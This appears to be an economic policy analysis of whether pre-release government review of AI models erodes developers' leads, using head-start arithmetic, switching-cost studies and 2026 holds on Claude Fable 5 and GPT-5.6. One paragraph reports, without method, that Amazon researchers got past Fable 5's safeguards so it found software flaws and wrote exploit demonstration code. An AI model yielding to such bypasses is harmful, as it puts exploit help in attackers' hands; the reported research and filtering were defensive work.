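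Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a sign that a lead of six to 12 months had collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Both reactions rest on early results. CAISI published only a preliminary comparison, and its cyber estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind on private tests, so the 133 days are a better working figure than the 37, though Kimi K3 shortened the lag by either measure.

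Some figures measure a lead in performance rather than time. The Stanford AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April 2026 (Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026)). Converting a gap in scores to months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. Edwards and Emberson report a gap of four months and a gap of 8 points, which seem inconsistent because 8 points would take about seven months at 14 points a year. This is partly because the frontier was moving unusually fast, gaining 8.7 points between November 2025 and April 2026.

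All these estimates compare publicly available models. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues that the gap between public models was under two months in the spring of 2026, but that the real gap was about six. Anthropic was running Mythos internally in February, whereas Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it, though the Moonshot timing is a guess. American developers do hold finished models for a while before release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that one outside user had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months" before its general release on 9 July.

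### The head-start rule

Suppose a developer would launch g days before a rival has an equally good model. A review delays the developer, and a review may delay the rival too. Only the difference between the two counts:

extra delay = the developer's effective delay − the rival's effective delay

If the extra delay is longer than the developer's head start, g, the rival launches first. If it is shorter, the developer still launches first but loses a share of its head start equal to the extra delay divided by g.

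The table applies the rule to five head starts from 2025 and 2026, assuming the rival does not wait at all. It uses the delays that a 30-day and a 90-day review would add for a developer with 21 days of other pre-launch work.

| Head start | Extra delay of 9 days | Extra delay of 69 days |
|---|---|---|
| 23 days (Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5.2) | loses 39% | rival launches 46 days earlier |
| 37 days (Claude Fable 5 over Kimi K3, as ranked by Artificial Analysis) | loses 24% | rival launches 32 days earlier |
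| 47 days (GPT-5.5 Pro over Claude Fable 5) | loses 19% | rival launches 22 days earlier |
| 133 days (GPT-5.4 Pro over Kimi K3) | loses 7% | loses 52% |
| 260 days (GPT-5 over DeepSeek V4 Pro) | loses 3% | loses 27% |

Close rivals are mostly American, so the same review would normally cover them. If it had delayed both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5 by 69 days, OpenAI would have kept its whole 47-day head start. The danger is that a review delays one developer's model longer than a close rival's. If GPT-5.5 Pro had waited 69 days because two other models were ahead of it in the queue, and Fable 5 had waited only 9, the 60-day difference would have exceeded OpenAI's lead and Fable 5 would have come out first.

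Chinese developers do not wait for an American review, so the full delay counts against the American company. The longer the company's lead, the better protected it is. A nine-day delay uses up 7% of a 133-day lead. A 69-day delay uses up about half of it, which is a serious loss even if no rival has overtaken the company. The case for worrying about China is much stronger for a 90-day review window than for a 30-day one, and stronger still for anyone who believes the 37-day estimate of the lead.

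OpenAI and Anthropic launched GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. When launches are that close, any extra delay for review puts the reviewed company second. A developer learns its head start, g, only when the rival launches, and a rival that hears about a hold may hurry. Launch dates show only which company came first. How much business a company loses by being second for three weeks depends on how readily customers switch.

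### Followers who learn from released models

Delaying the leader also delays the follower if part of the follower's work can start only once the leader's model is public. The rule so far leaves this out because it treats the rival's launch date as fixed. A follower can send the leader's public model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation, which is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch. It can also study what the leader's product does well and aim for the same.

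If c is the share of the leader's delay that passes on to the follower, the lead shrinks by (1 − c) times the leader's effective delay. With a 30-day delay and a 133-day head start, a follower that learns nothing from the release (c = 0) gains 30 days, or 23% of the lead. If half the delay passes on, it gains 15 days, or 11%. If the follower cannot make any progress without the leader's model, c is 1 and the lead does not change.

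Nobody has measured c. American officials and companies believe that copying helps, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports accusations of intellectual property theft and new threats from the Trump administration. Chinese models stayed between four and 14 months behind for three years, which could mean that each American release helped them keep up, or that Chinese companies had less computing power and did the same research later. Kimi K3 is a reason to keep c well below 1. It is by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a developer still needs the chips to train a model that size even if it trains on another model's answers.

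Followers also react to news of models they cannot use. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), and set out to at least double the size of every department. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the move, according to China AI Dispatch. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, so DeepSeek had little chance to train on its answers. A developer that announces a model and then holds it back for review warns its rivals while giving up sales. It could avoid the warning, though not the lost sales, by submitting the model quietly.

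### When AI helps to build AI

Many people in the industry expect AI systems to speed up AI research, which would make a month's delay matter more than it does today. When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.2 points behind Fable 5. At 14 points a year, a follower needs 134 days to close that gap, and a 30-day delay to the leader's release gives it 22% of that time. If progress ran twice as fast for everyone, closing the gap would take 67 days and the same delay would give the follower 45% of that time. Opponents of review are right that a delay of fixed length gives up more of a lead as progress speeds up.

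It is harder to say whether this has begun. Some reports from inside the companies suggest it has, such as the doubled productivity that some Anthropic employees reported with Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also shows that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before. Launches have become more frequent too, and Artificial Analysis wrote in November that Google was still speeding up its releases.

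But that change of pace dates from April 2024 and roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since September 2024, a straight line has fitted the record scores well. The models that engineers use for their own work improved greatly over those two years, so if they were already speeding up research a lot, the line should have started to bend upward. Shorter periods give contradictory results. Between October 2025 and April 2026 the record climbed at 21 points a year, which on its own looks like an acceleration, but over the next 112 days it rose by only 0.8 points.

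This evidence has two weaknesses. Employees are estimating their own productivity, not measuring it, and doubling one engineer's productivity may not double the speed of a laboratory that is waiting for chips. Public scores cover only what companies have released, so a speed-up inside a laboratory would show up in them late. The scores up to August 2026 make a large, sustained acceleration before that summer unlikely, but they do not rule out a more recent one.

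Even if AI speeds up AI research, a review before release does not necessarily slow the reviewed company's research, because the company can keep using the model internally. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. During a 30-day hold, the company's researchers would do the equivalent of 36 days of work, while rivals without the model would do 30. The hold would therefore add 6 days to the company's research lead compared with an immediate public launch, which would have given rivals the model too. But the company would also lose a month of revenue and user feedback, both of which help it develop the next model. Which effect is larger depends on how much the model helps researchers and how tight the company's finances are.

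A rule that also restricted internal use would reverse the calculation, because the developer would lose 30 days of faster research while a foreign rival lost none. Executive Order 14409 does not restrict internal use, but a government worried about what models do inside laboratories would have a reason to extend the rule. The faster AI research became, the more progress the developer would lose under such an extension.

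## Whether customers stay with the first good model

When a model launches 30 days late, customers who waited for it or tried a rival's model in the meantime may come straight back, in which case the developer loses at most a month of their spending. If customers stay with the rival, the developer loses years of their spending.

Customers stay with a supplier when the switching cost is high. This cost is everything they spend or risk by changing supplier, such as rewriting software, retraining staff or breaking something that works. Some customers use several suppliers at once, which economists call multihoming, and can move work between them cheaply. An order-of-entry advantage is the market share that a company gains by launching before its rivals, beyond what its price and quality would earn. A review can make a developer lose customers permanently only if this advantage is large in AI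 and lasts through the next few launches.

### Pioneers in other industries

In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) gave three reasons why an early company might keep its lead. It can get ahead in technology through experience or patents, it can secure scarce resources such as good sites, and its customers may face switching costs. They also explained why latecomers often win. Copying costs less than inventing, latecomers can see what customers turned out to want, and established companies react slowly when technology changes.

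An AI company keeps its chips and engineers working and continues its research while a finished model waits for release, so any lasting harm from a review would have to come mostly from switching costs.

*Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories to measure how often pioneers keep their markets. Earlier studies had found that pioneers did very well, but those studies left out failed companies and relied on the survivors' own accounts of who came first. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of the pioneers had failed, and that pioneers' average market share was about 10%. The brands that led during the early growth years did far better, and they had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average.

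If companies with a head start of many years so often lost their markets, a seven-week lead will rarely protect one by itself. But the successful brands were the ones leading when their markets began to grow quickly, and AI may be at that stage now. Golder and Tellis studied mostly consumer goods, and buyers can switch brands at their next purchase. Software built around one supplier's model could be harder to move to another.

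### How long early users stay

The best-known evidence that AI users stay with a model is *State of AI* (2026, first published in December 2025). It analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which companies measure and charge for AI use.) OpenRouter did the analysis with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has lobbied on AI rules. A finding that early customers stay supports the case against delaying launches.

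OpenRouter and a16z grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and counted how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. They think these users had work that no earlier model could do, built their software around the first model that could, and then had little reason to switch. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which offered no such advance, never had a loyal group. In an essay for a16z, *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, Aubakirova (2025) concluded that the first model to reach a new level of capability "locks in the lion's share of loyal users".

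If that is right, a few weeks' delay at the wrong moment could lose a developer its best customers permanently. The evidence for this is limited, though. Even in the most loyal groups, only about 40% of users remained by the fifth month, and Aubakirova's essay gives a lower figure for Gemini, almost 35%. Google had also offered preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March 2025, so some of the June group were probably existing users moving to the final version. The study's most extreme case of early loyalty is GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that was not the first to reach a new level of capability. People who try a model in its launch month may also be keener than those who come later, whichever company launches first.

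Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, followed individual OpenRouter accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. They pooled all the starting groups instead of picking out the loyal ones. They compared five companies and found that, of the accounts that first used a given company's models, the share still active in the twelfth week ranged from 6.4% for Meta to 12.8% for Anthropic. These figures are lower than a16z's partly because being active in one particular week is a stricter test than coming back at any point in a month.

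By spending, only 35% of the top ten models were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten companies. This suggests that a company can lose first place for a few weeks without losing its position in the market.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and Nagle and Yue (2025) put its traffic at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Ordinary businesses are probably more loyal than the OpenRouter figures imply.

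### Whom a new model takes customers from

A late launch helps a rival only if the new model would have taken customers from that rival or kept them from switching to it. Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter data from January to April 2025 to see where a new model's users come from. The number of users rose quickly after a release and levelled off within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of rival companies' models hardly changed. If Anthropic had released it a month later, most of those people would presumably have kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that month.

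*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the rest of 2025 and added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Two other launches, Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, added to total use without visibly taking much from other models. Delaying such a model by a month loses a month of new use, and a rival with a similar product could pick some of it up.

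Fradkin also found that many apps use several models, which should make it easier for customers to return to a late developer. On Azure, however, most firms mostly used one model, and Demirer and colleagues think those that used several were mainly experimenting. Using several models is not clearly becoming more common either. In Borri and colleagues' data, the share of applications using at least two models fell from 38.3% in January 2025 to 35.8% in April 2026.

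Researchers disagree about whether the leaders are secure. The 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still reports frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. Borri and colleagues had data on both customers' spending and their token use. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the market became less concentrated when measured by tokens, but the standard index of concentration among model makers rose by 72% when measured by spending. Customers spread their cheap, high-volume work widely while giving more of their money to a few companies.

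### How much work it takes to switch

Companies regularly shut down old models, and every application that uses one must then change. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for the changes that programmers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand. The table covers 3,931 changes away from models that had already shut down.

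| Type of application | Share of applications | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Uses tools or agents | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a document store | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training on the customer's data | 2% | 14 | 693 |

For most of these applications, changing model takes a few minutes of typing. The programmers had to change something anyway, so moving to another company would often have taken little extra work. Yet among the 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% switched to a different company, and another 16% added a second supplier beside the first. Programmers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the others.

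A late upgrade gives customers less reason to leave than a shutdown does, because the old model still works. Kim's results therefore suggest that a 30-day delay would drive away few existing customers. Most customers stayed even when leaving required little rewriting of code, so that work cannot be the main thing that keeps them. Habit, existing accounts and the supplier's suggested replacement probably matter more. But many of these projects are small, and a large company with thousands of users has to retest far more than six lines of code.

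### Business customers between 2025 and spring 2026

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, uses data from more than 50,000 American businesses to track which AI companies they pay. The figures below come from VentureBeat (2026), except the March row, which is calculated from the monthly changes VentureBeat reports.

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
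|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 7.9% | about 32% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

OpenAI had the best-known product and four times as many business customers in April 2025, but a year later it was behind. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that in AI "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness". This reversal is strong evidence against a lasting advantage for early entrants among business customers.

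Still, Anthropic mostly gained customers without taking them from OpenAI. OpenAI's share was almost the same at the end of the year as at the start, after a peak of about 36.5% in mid-2025. Only 50.6% of the businesses paid for any AI in April 2026, so at least 16% must have paid both companies, nearly a third of those buying AI. Uber's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so heavily that the company spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber was also testing Codex, OpenAI's rival product.

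Businesses buying AI for the first time were less evenly divided. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of the contests for them between the two companies. If a developer does lose customers because of a delay, first-time buyers are the most likely to go elsewhere, because they have no existing provider to leave.

But OpenAI led Epoch AI's index throughout the months in which Anthropic overtook it among businesses, so these buyers were not choosing Claude for higher scores. Kharazian thought Claude Code and Codex were roughly comparable and noted that Codex was cheaper. Demand for Anthropic's products also kept growing despite outages and usage limits. Kharazian suggested that some buyers chose Claude as a mark of identity, after Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms won it public sympathy. If customers put up with usage limits for months, a few weeks' wait for an upgrade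 would probably not have driven many of them away.

Ramp's data count how many businesses pay, regardless of the amount, and leave out employees who use free tools. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's largest customers do not pay by credit card. Ramp does count payments by invoice, but its customers are not a representative sample of American businesses.

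### Why the best model sold modestly

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses bought from Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and 11.4% of their spending there. Those shares mean a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as one from Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, cost no more per token than OpenAI's other models and made up 25% of the tokens these businesses bought from OpenAI. Kharazian concluded that businesses will not pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Fable 5 was off sale for part of June, which may also have slowed its adoption.

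Customers do not always choose the cheapest model. In 2025 Nagle and Yue found that closed models took about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at roughly six times the price of open ones. Across all models in *State of AI*, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, though this understates the effect of price because better models also tend to cost more. Customers paid much more for a model that could do the job, but in 2026 more models could do it, so customers had less reason to pay for the best one.

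Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some businesses were making cheaper standard models the default for all staff, and that the most expensive models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Even so, at most 6.4% of the businesses that bought AI used open-weight models through the hosting services Ramp tracks.

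Delaying a company's best model therefore puts only part of its business at risk. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 a month late, and every buyer had gone to a rival for that month, it would have lost about 11% of what these businesses spent with it. It would have lost less if some buyers had used an older Claude model while they waited.

Investors seem to think that a strong model alone does not take customers from the established American companies. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices around two Chinese launches. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%, while futures tied to the value of Anthropic fell 1.8% and those tied to OpenAI fell 5.0%. Taboga's explanation is that customers also buy reliable capacity, contracts they trust and links to other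 software, which a rival with an equally good model still lacks. Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone. Other news moved markets in the same days, including fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not claim that Kimi K3 caused the price changes.

### Two chatbots held back in 2022

Anthropic and Google both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had chosen not to release them to the public. Their cases are the closest thing to a test of how much a developer loses by delaying release for a long time while a rival goes ahead.

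Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023, at least eight months after training that first version and 104 days after ChatGPT launched.

Google had shown its chatbot LaMDA at a conference in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public demonstration, and that executives refused because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. After ChatGPT's success, Google rushed out a chatbot called Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value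 in a day. Bard opened to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT.

By then ChatGPT had passed an estimated 100 million monthly users, and OpenAI has kept much of its lead among the public. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, according to VentureBeat, far more than Anthropic's Claude. Google recovered better than Anthropic. It renamed Bard Gemini, built it into products that people already used, and reported more than 650 million monthly users in October 2025. It also briefly had the top-scoring model that autumn. Anthropic never caught up among the public, but by 2026 it had more business customers than OpenAI, according to Ramp.

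Ordinary users probably find it harder to switch models than programmers do. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines the campaign by ChatGPT users to keep GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it. People had learned how the model behaved and built habits around it, so they initially valued an equally capable replacement less. The same process would favour whichever chatbot people learned to use first. But these users were objecting to an upgrade, so they would have preferred a delay to the new model.

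No one can know how Claude would have done if Anthropic had launched it in 2022. Anthropic was a small company then and might not have had the computing capacity to serve 100 million people. Still, it plausibly lost a place in the consumer market by waiting, and it has not regained that place in more than three years. This is the best example in AI of a lasting loss from launching late.

Both companies waited much longer than any review window under discussion, since eight months is almost three times the 90 days in the draft order. They also held back a kind of product that was new to the public, at a time when almost nobody had a chatbot to stay loyal to. Most reviews today would delay the next version of a product people already use, so customers could keep using the older model in the meantime. A 30-day delay is riskier for a model that makes a new kind of product possible, because its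 first users have not yet formed habits with any company's product.

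## What happened when two models were held back in the summer of 2026

Anthropic and Google held back their chatbots in 2022 for far longer than any proposed review would take. In the summer of 2026 the US government held back two models for periods much closer to the 30-day window. Most customers went without Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By then several companies were publishing monthly figures on which AI models businesses used and paid for, so it is possible to check whether rivals gained customers.

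### How the government held them back

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a few trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June it received a government order barring every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models, including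 Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the dispute by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model point out software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

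Fable 5 came back on different terms. Anthropic's new filter, trained to block Amazon's technique, also flagged more harmless coding requests, which went to Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they would have to pay per use. Users complained, and Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anyone who gave up on Fable 5 in July may have been reacting to these terms rather than to the 19 days without it.

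OpenAI's hold was more orderly. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes. At the government's request, it offered them only to companies that officials had approved, about 20 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July.

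Neither episode was the kind of review that Executive Order 14409 describes. The government recalled Fable 5 after launch, so customers lost a product they had started to use, which cannot happen when a review comes before release. The GPT-5.6 hold is a better guide to the effects of such a review because customers had never had the model and could keep using GPT-5.5. But it lasted only 13 days, so it gives little evidence of what a 90-day wait would do.

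Rivals' release schedules also affected how much they could gain. Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored only 0.8 points lower on Epoch AI's index, well inside the margin of error. Google was under no restriction, but it had little new to offer. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro was promised for June but slipped to July, as Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) noted.

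### Z.ai's gains on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) argues that Anthropic lost part of its market because of the suspension and that most of the lost share went to Z.ai, a Beijing developer that released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the same days. The analysis uses daily OpenRouter data and counts prompt tokens, the text customers send to a model.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
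|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% |

Anthropic's fall of 3.1 points is measured from the week of the Fable 5 launch, when many people were trying the new model. Measured from the week before, the fall was 1.5 points. Total traffic grew by about a third in those weeks, from roughly 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens before the launch to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. That was still 5% less than in the launch week.

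The table also overstates Z.ai's rise by showing it starting from nothing. Its older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion prompt tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic. The table probably leaves it out because the shares cover only the most heavily used models. The eight companies' shares add up to 99.8% in the first week, which leaves almost no room for Alibaba, Mistral and the other developers on OpenRouter. If GLM-5.1 is counted throughout, Z.ai went from about 2% to about 7% in two weeks. That is still a large gain, but Anthropic's loss of 1.5 points could account for less than a third of it. DeepSeek lost 6.8 points over the same period and Google lost 3.2.

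OpenRouter's own charts cannot confirm the June percentages because they use different units. Its model rankings count prompts and answers together, its market share chart counts requests, and OpenRouter warns that none of them measures users or spending. Z.ai still had a large share of requests in the week of 19 October, at 10.7% compared with Anthropic's 5.5%.

The daily figures are the best clue to what caused the jump. If customers had moved to Z.ai because they lost Fable 5, some should have arrived soon after the evening of 12 June.

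| Day in June | Z.ai's prompt tokens (billions) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12, daily average | 63 | Fable 5 launches on the 9th and goes offline on the 12th |
| Saturday 13 | 42 | |
| Sunday 14 | 36 | |
| Monday 15 | 50 | |
| Tuesday 16 | 262 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 |
| Wednesday 17 | 600 | Z.ai publishes the model's parameters |
| 22–30, daily average | about 330 | |

Z.ai's traffic was below its usual level for three days after Fable 5 disappeared, including a working Monday, then rose sharply when GLM-5.2 became available. The new model, rather than the gap left by Fable 5, therefore probably started the increase. The suspension may still have made the increase larger. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and press coverage linked the two events for weeks. Some teams may also have needed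 a few days to pick a replacement.

GLM-5.2 was also about a tenth of Fable 5's price, which would have drawn some customers even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. The saving on a whole task was smaller, because GLM-5.2 used about as many tokens as Opus 4.8 and more than twice as many as GPT-5.5.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to try cheap new models. In the week before Fable 5's launch, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent already had two-thirds of the traffic in the table. The investor Tunguz describes how the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi around the turn of the year, and later launches changed the ranking again. GLM-5.2's rise fits that pattern, and the model might well have risen similarly if it had launched in any other month.

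### Tokens, dollars and paying businesses

A customer who moves a million tokens from an expensive model to a cheap one gives the new developer as much traffic as a customer who moves them to another expensive model, but much less money. The web hosting company Vercel runs a service like OpenRouter, called AI Gateway, and publishes each developer's share of both tokens and spending, with every request valued at list prices. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July.

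Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* gives the number of American businesses paying each company in June, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives the number for July. The May business figures in the table below are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for June.

| Measure | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 65% | 61% | 65.1% |
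| Open-weight developers' share of spending on Vercel's gateway | under 4% | under 4% | 8.6% |
| Businesses in Ramp's sample paying Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Businesses in Ramp's sample paying OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |

On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell by four points in June, when Fable 5 was mostly unavailable, and recovered in full in July. Most of the difference went to OpenAI, another American company, whose share rose only from 13.3% to 16.1%. Open-weight developers had 29% of the tokens in June but under 4% of the spending. Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, so the June drop may have had nothing to do with Fable 5.

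The Chinese developers' share of spending more than doubled in July, and over 90% of the growth went to Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic's share also rose that month, though, and Google accounted for most of the share that the large American companies lost. In the two weeks after GLM-5.2's launch, its customer count grew much faster than its traffic, which suggests that many teams were trying it out before giving it real work.

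Vercel also found that when Fable 5 came back, daily use returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned while the customers were different. The share of new teams doesn't show how many early teams left, because the model had been on sale for only four days in June. If 100 teams had tried it in those four days, all 100 had come back, and 900 others had tried it during July, nine in ten would be new even though nobody had left. But if all the early teams had come back and used the model as much as before, the newcomers would have pushed total use above its old level, so some early teams must have left or used it less. People often use a model most heavily in its first days, so some of that drop would probably have happened without a suspension.

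Ramp's count shows no sign that businesses left Anthropic. Anthropic's share rose 1.4 points in June, the month of the suspension, 1.1 points in July and 0.34 points in August, when it reached 43.8%. OpenAI's share hardly moved in June or July. The monthly changes are safer to compare than the levels, because both companies' shares jumped about seven points between April and May, and Ramp's sample had grown from over 50,000 businesses to about 70,000.

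This count would miss a partial loss. A company that stopped using Fable 5 but kept paying for Opus 4.8 still counts as an Anthropic customer, and so does one that moved half its work to GLM-5.2. But Ramp also found that the share of AI-buying businesses using services that host open models rose by only 0.2 points in July, to 6.1%, and that first-time buyers were still choosing American companies. A wave of businesses leaving Anthropic for Chinese models should have shown up in that data.

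### What the delays cost in revenue

Neither company's revenue visibly suffered. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, which included the first 18 days of the suspension, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the same quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*.

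The programmer Willison (2026) summarised more recent figures that the Financial Times got from people who knew the companies' finances. The figures are annualised, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Anthropic's rate rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's had grown 35% since the end of June, to more than $40 billion, which the newspaper credited to the launch of GPT-5.6 after a sluggish start to the year. None of these figures isolates June, so they would not show whether Anthropic's growth slowed during the suspension and then picked up again.

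A rough calculation shows why a dip would be hard to see. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion in 19 days. After Fable 5 returned, it made up about 11% of what Ramp's businesses spent on Anthropic's models, and Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that the share then stalled. If Fable 5 would have earned the same share during the suspension, and no customers switched to another Claude model, Anthropic lost about $270 million, or a little over 2% of the quarter's revenue. Using Fable 5's share of Anthropic's July sales on Vercel's gateway, about 20%, would raise the estimate to about $500 million. The actual loss was probably smaller than either estimate, since many customers must have gone back to Opus 4.8. In Ramp's July breakdown, which Willison reproduces, businesses spent 3.5 times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5.

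OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by about $10 billion after it launched GPT-5.6. If the 13-day hold delayed that whole rise by 13 days, OpenAI lost 13 days' worth of the $10 billion, or about $370 million. The loss is the same whether revenue climbed quickly or slowly, as long as the delay did not change the shape of the climb. This is a high estimate because it assumes that GPT-5.6 caused the entire rise, and it is less than 1% of a year's revenue at the new rate.

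The important assumption is that the rise came late but was no smaller. It would have been smaller if customers had given up waiting and settled with a rival. No one can observe what a launch on 26 June would have earned, but a 35% increase within about seven weeks does not look like the result of lost customers. Ramp's businesses also spent about a third more on GPT-5.6 Sol than on Fable 5 in July, even though Sol had been on general sale for eight fewer days. Price is a likely reason. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

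OpenAI was also lucky with the dates. The strongest Chinese model of the summer, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6's general release. If GPT-5.6 had been held for 30 days from 26 June, it would have come out ten days after Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored below Sol on both main indices, but it was good enough to win work from closed models. By the end of July it was the eighth most used model on Vercel's gateway.

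### The cost of not knowing

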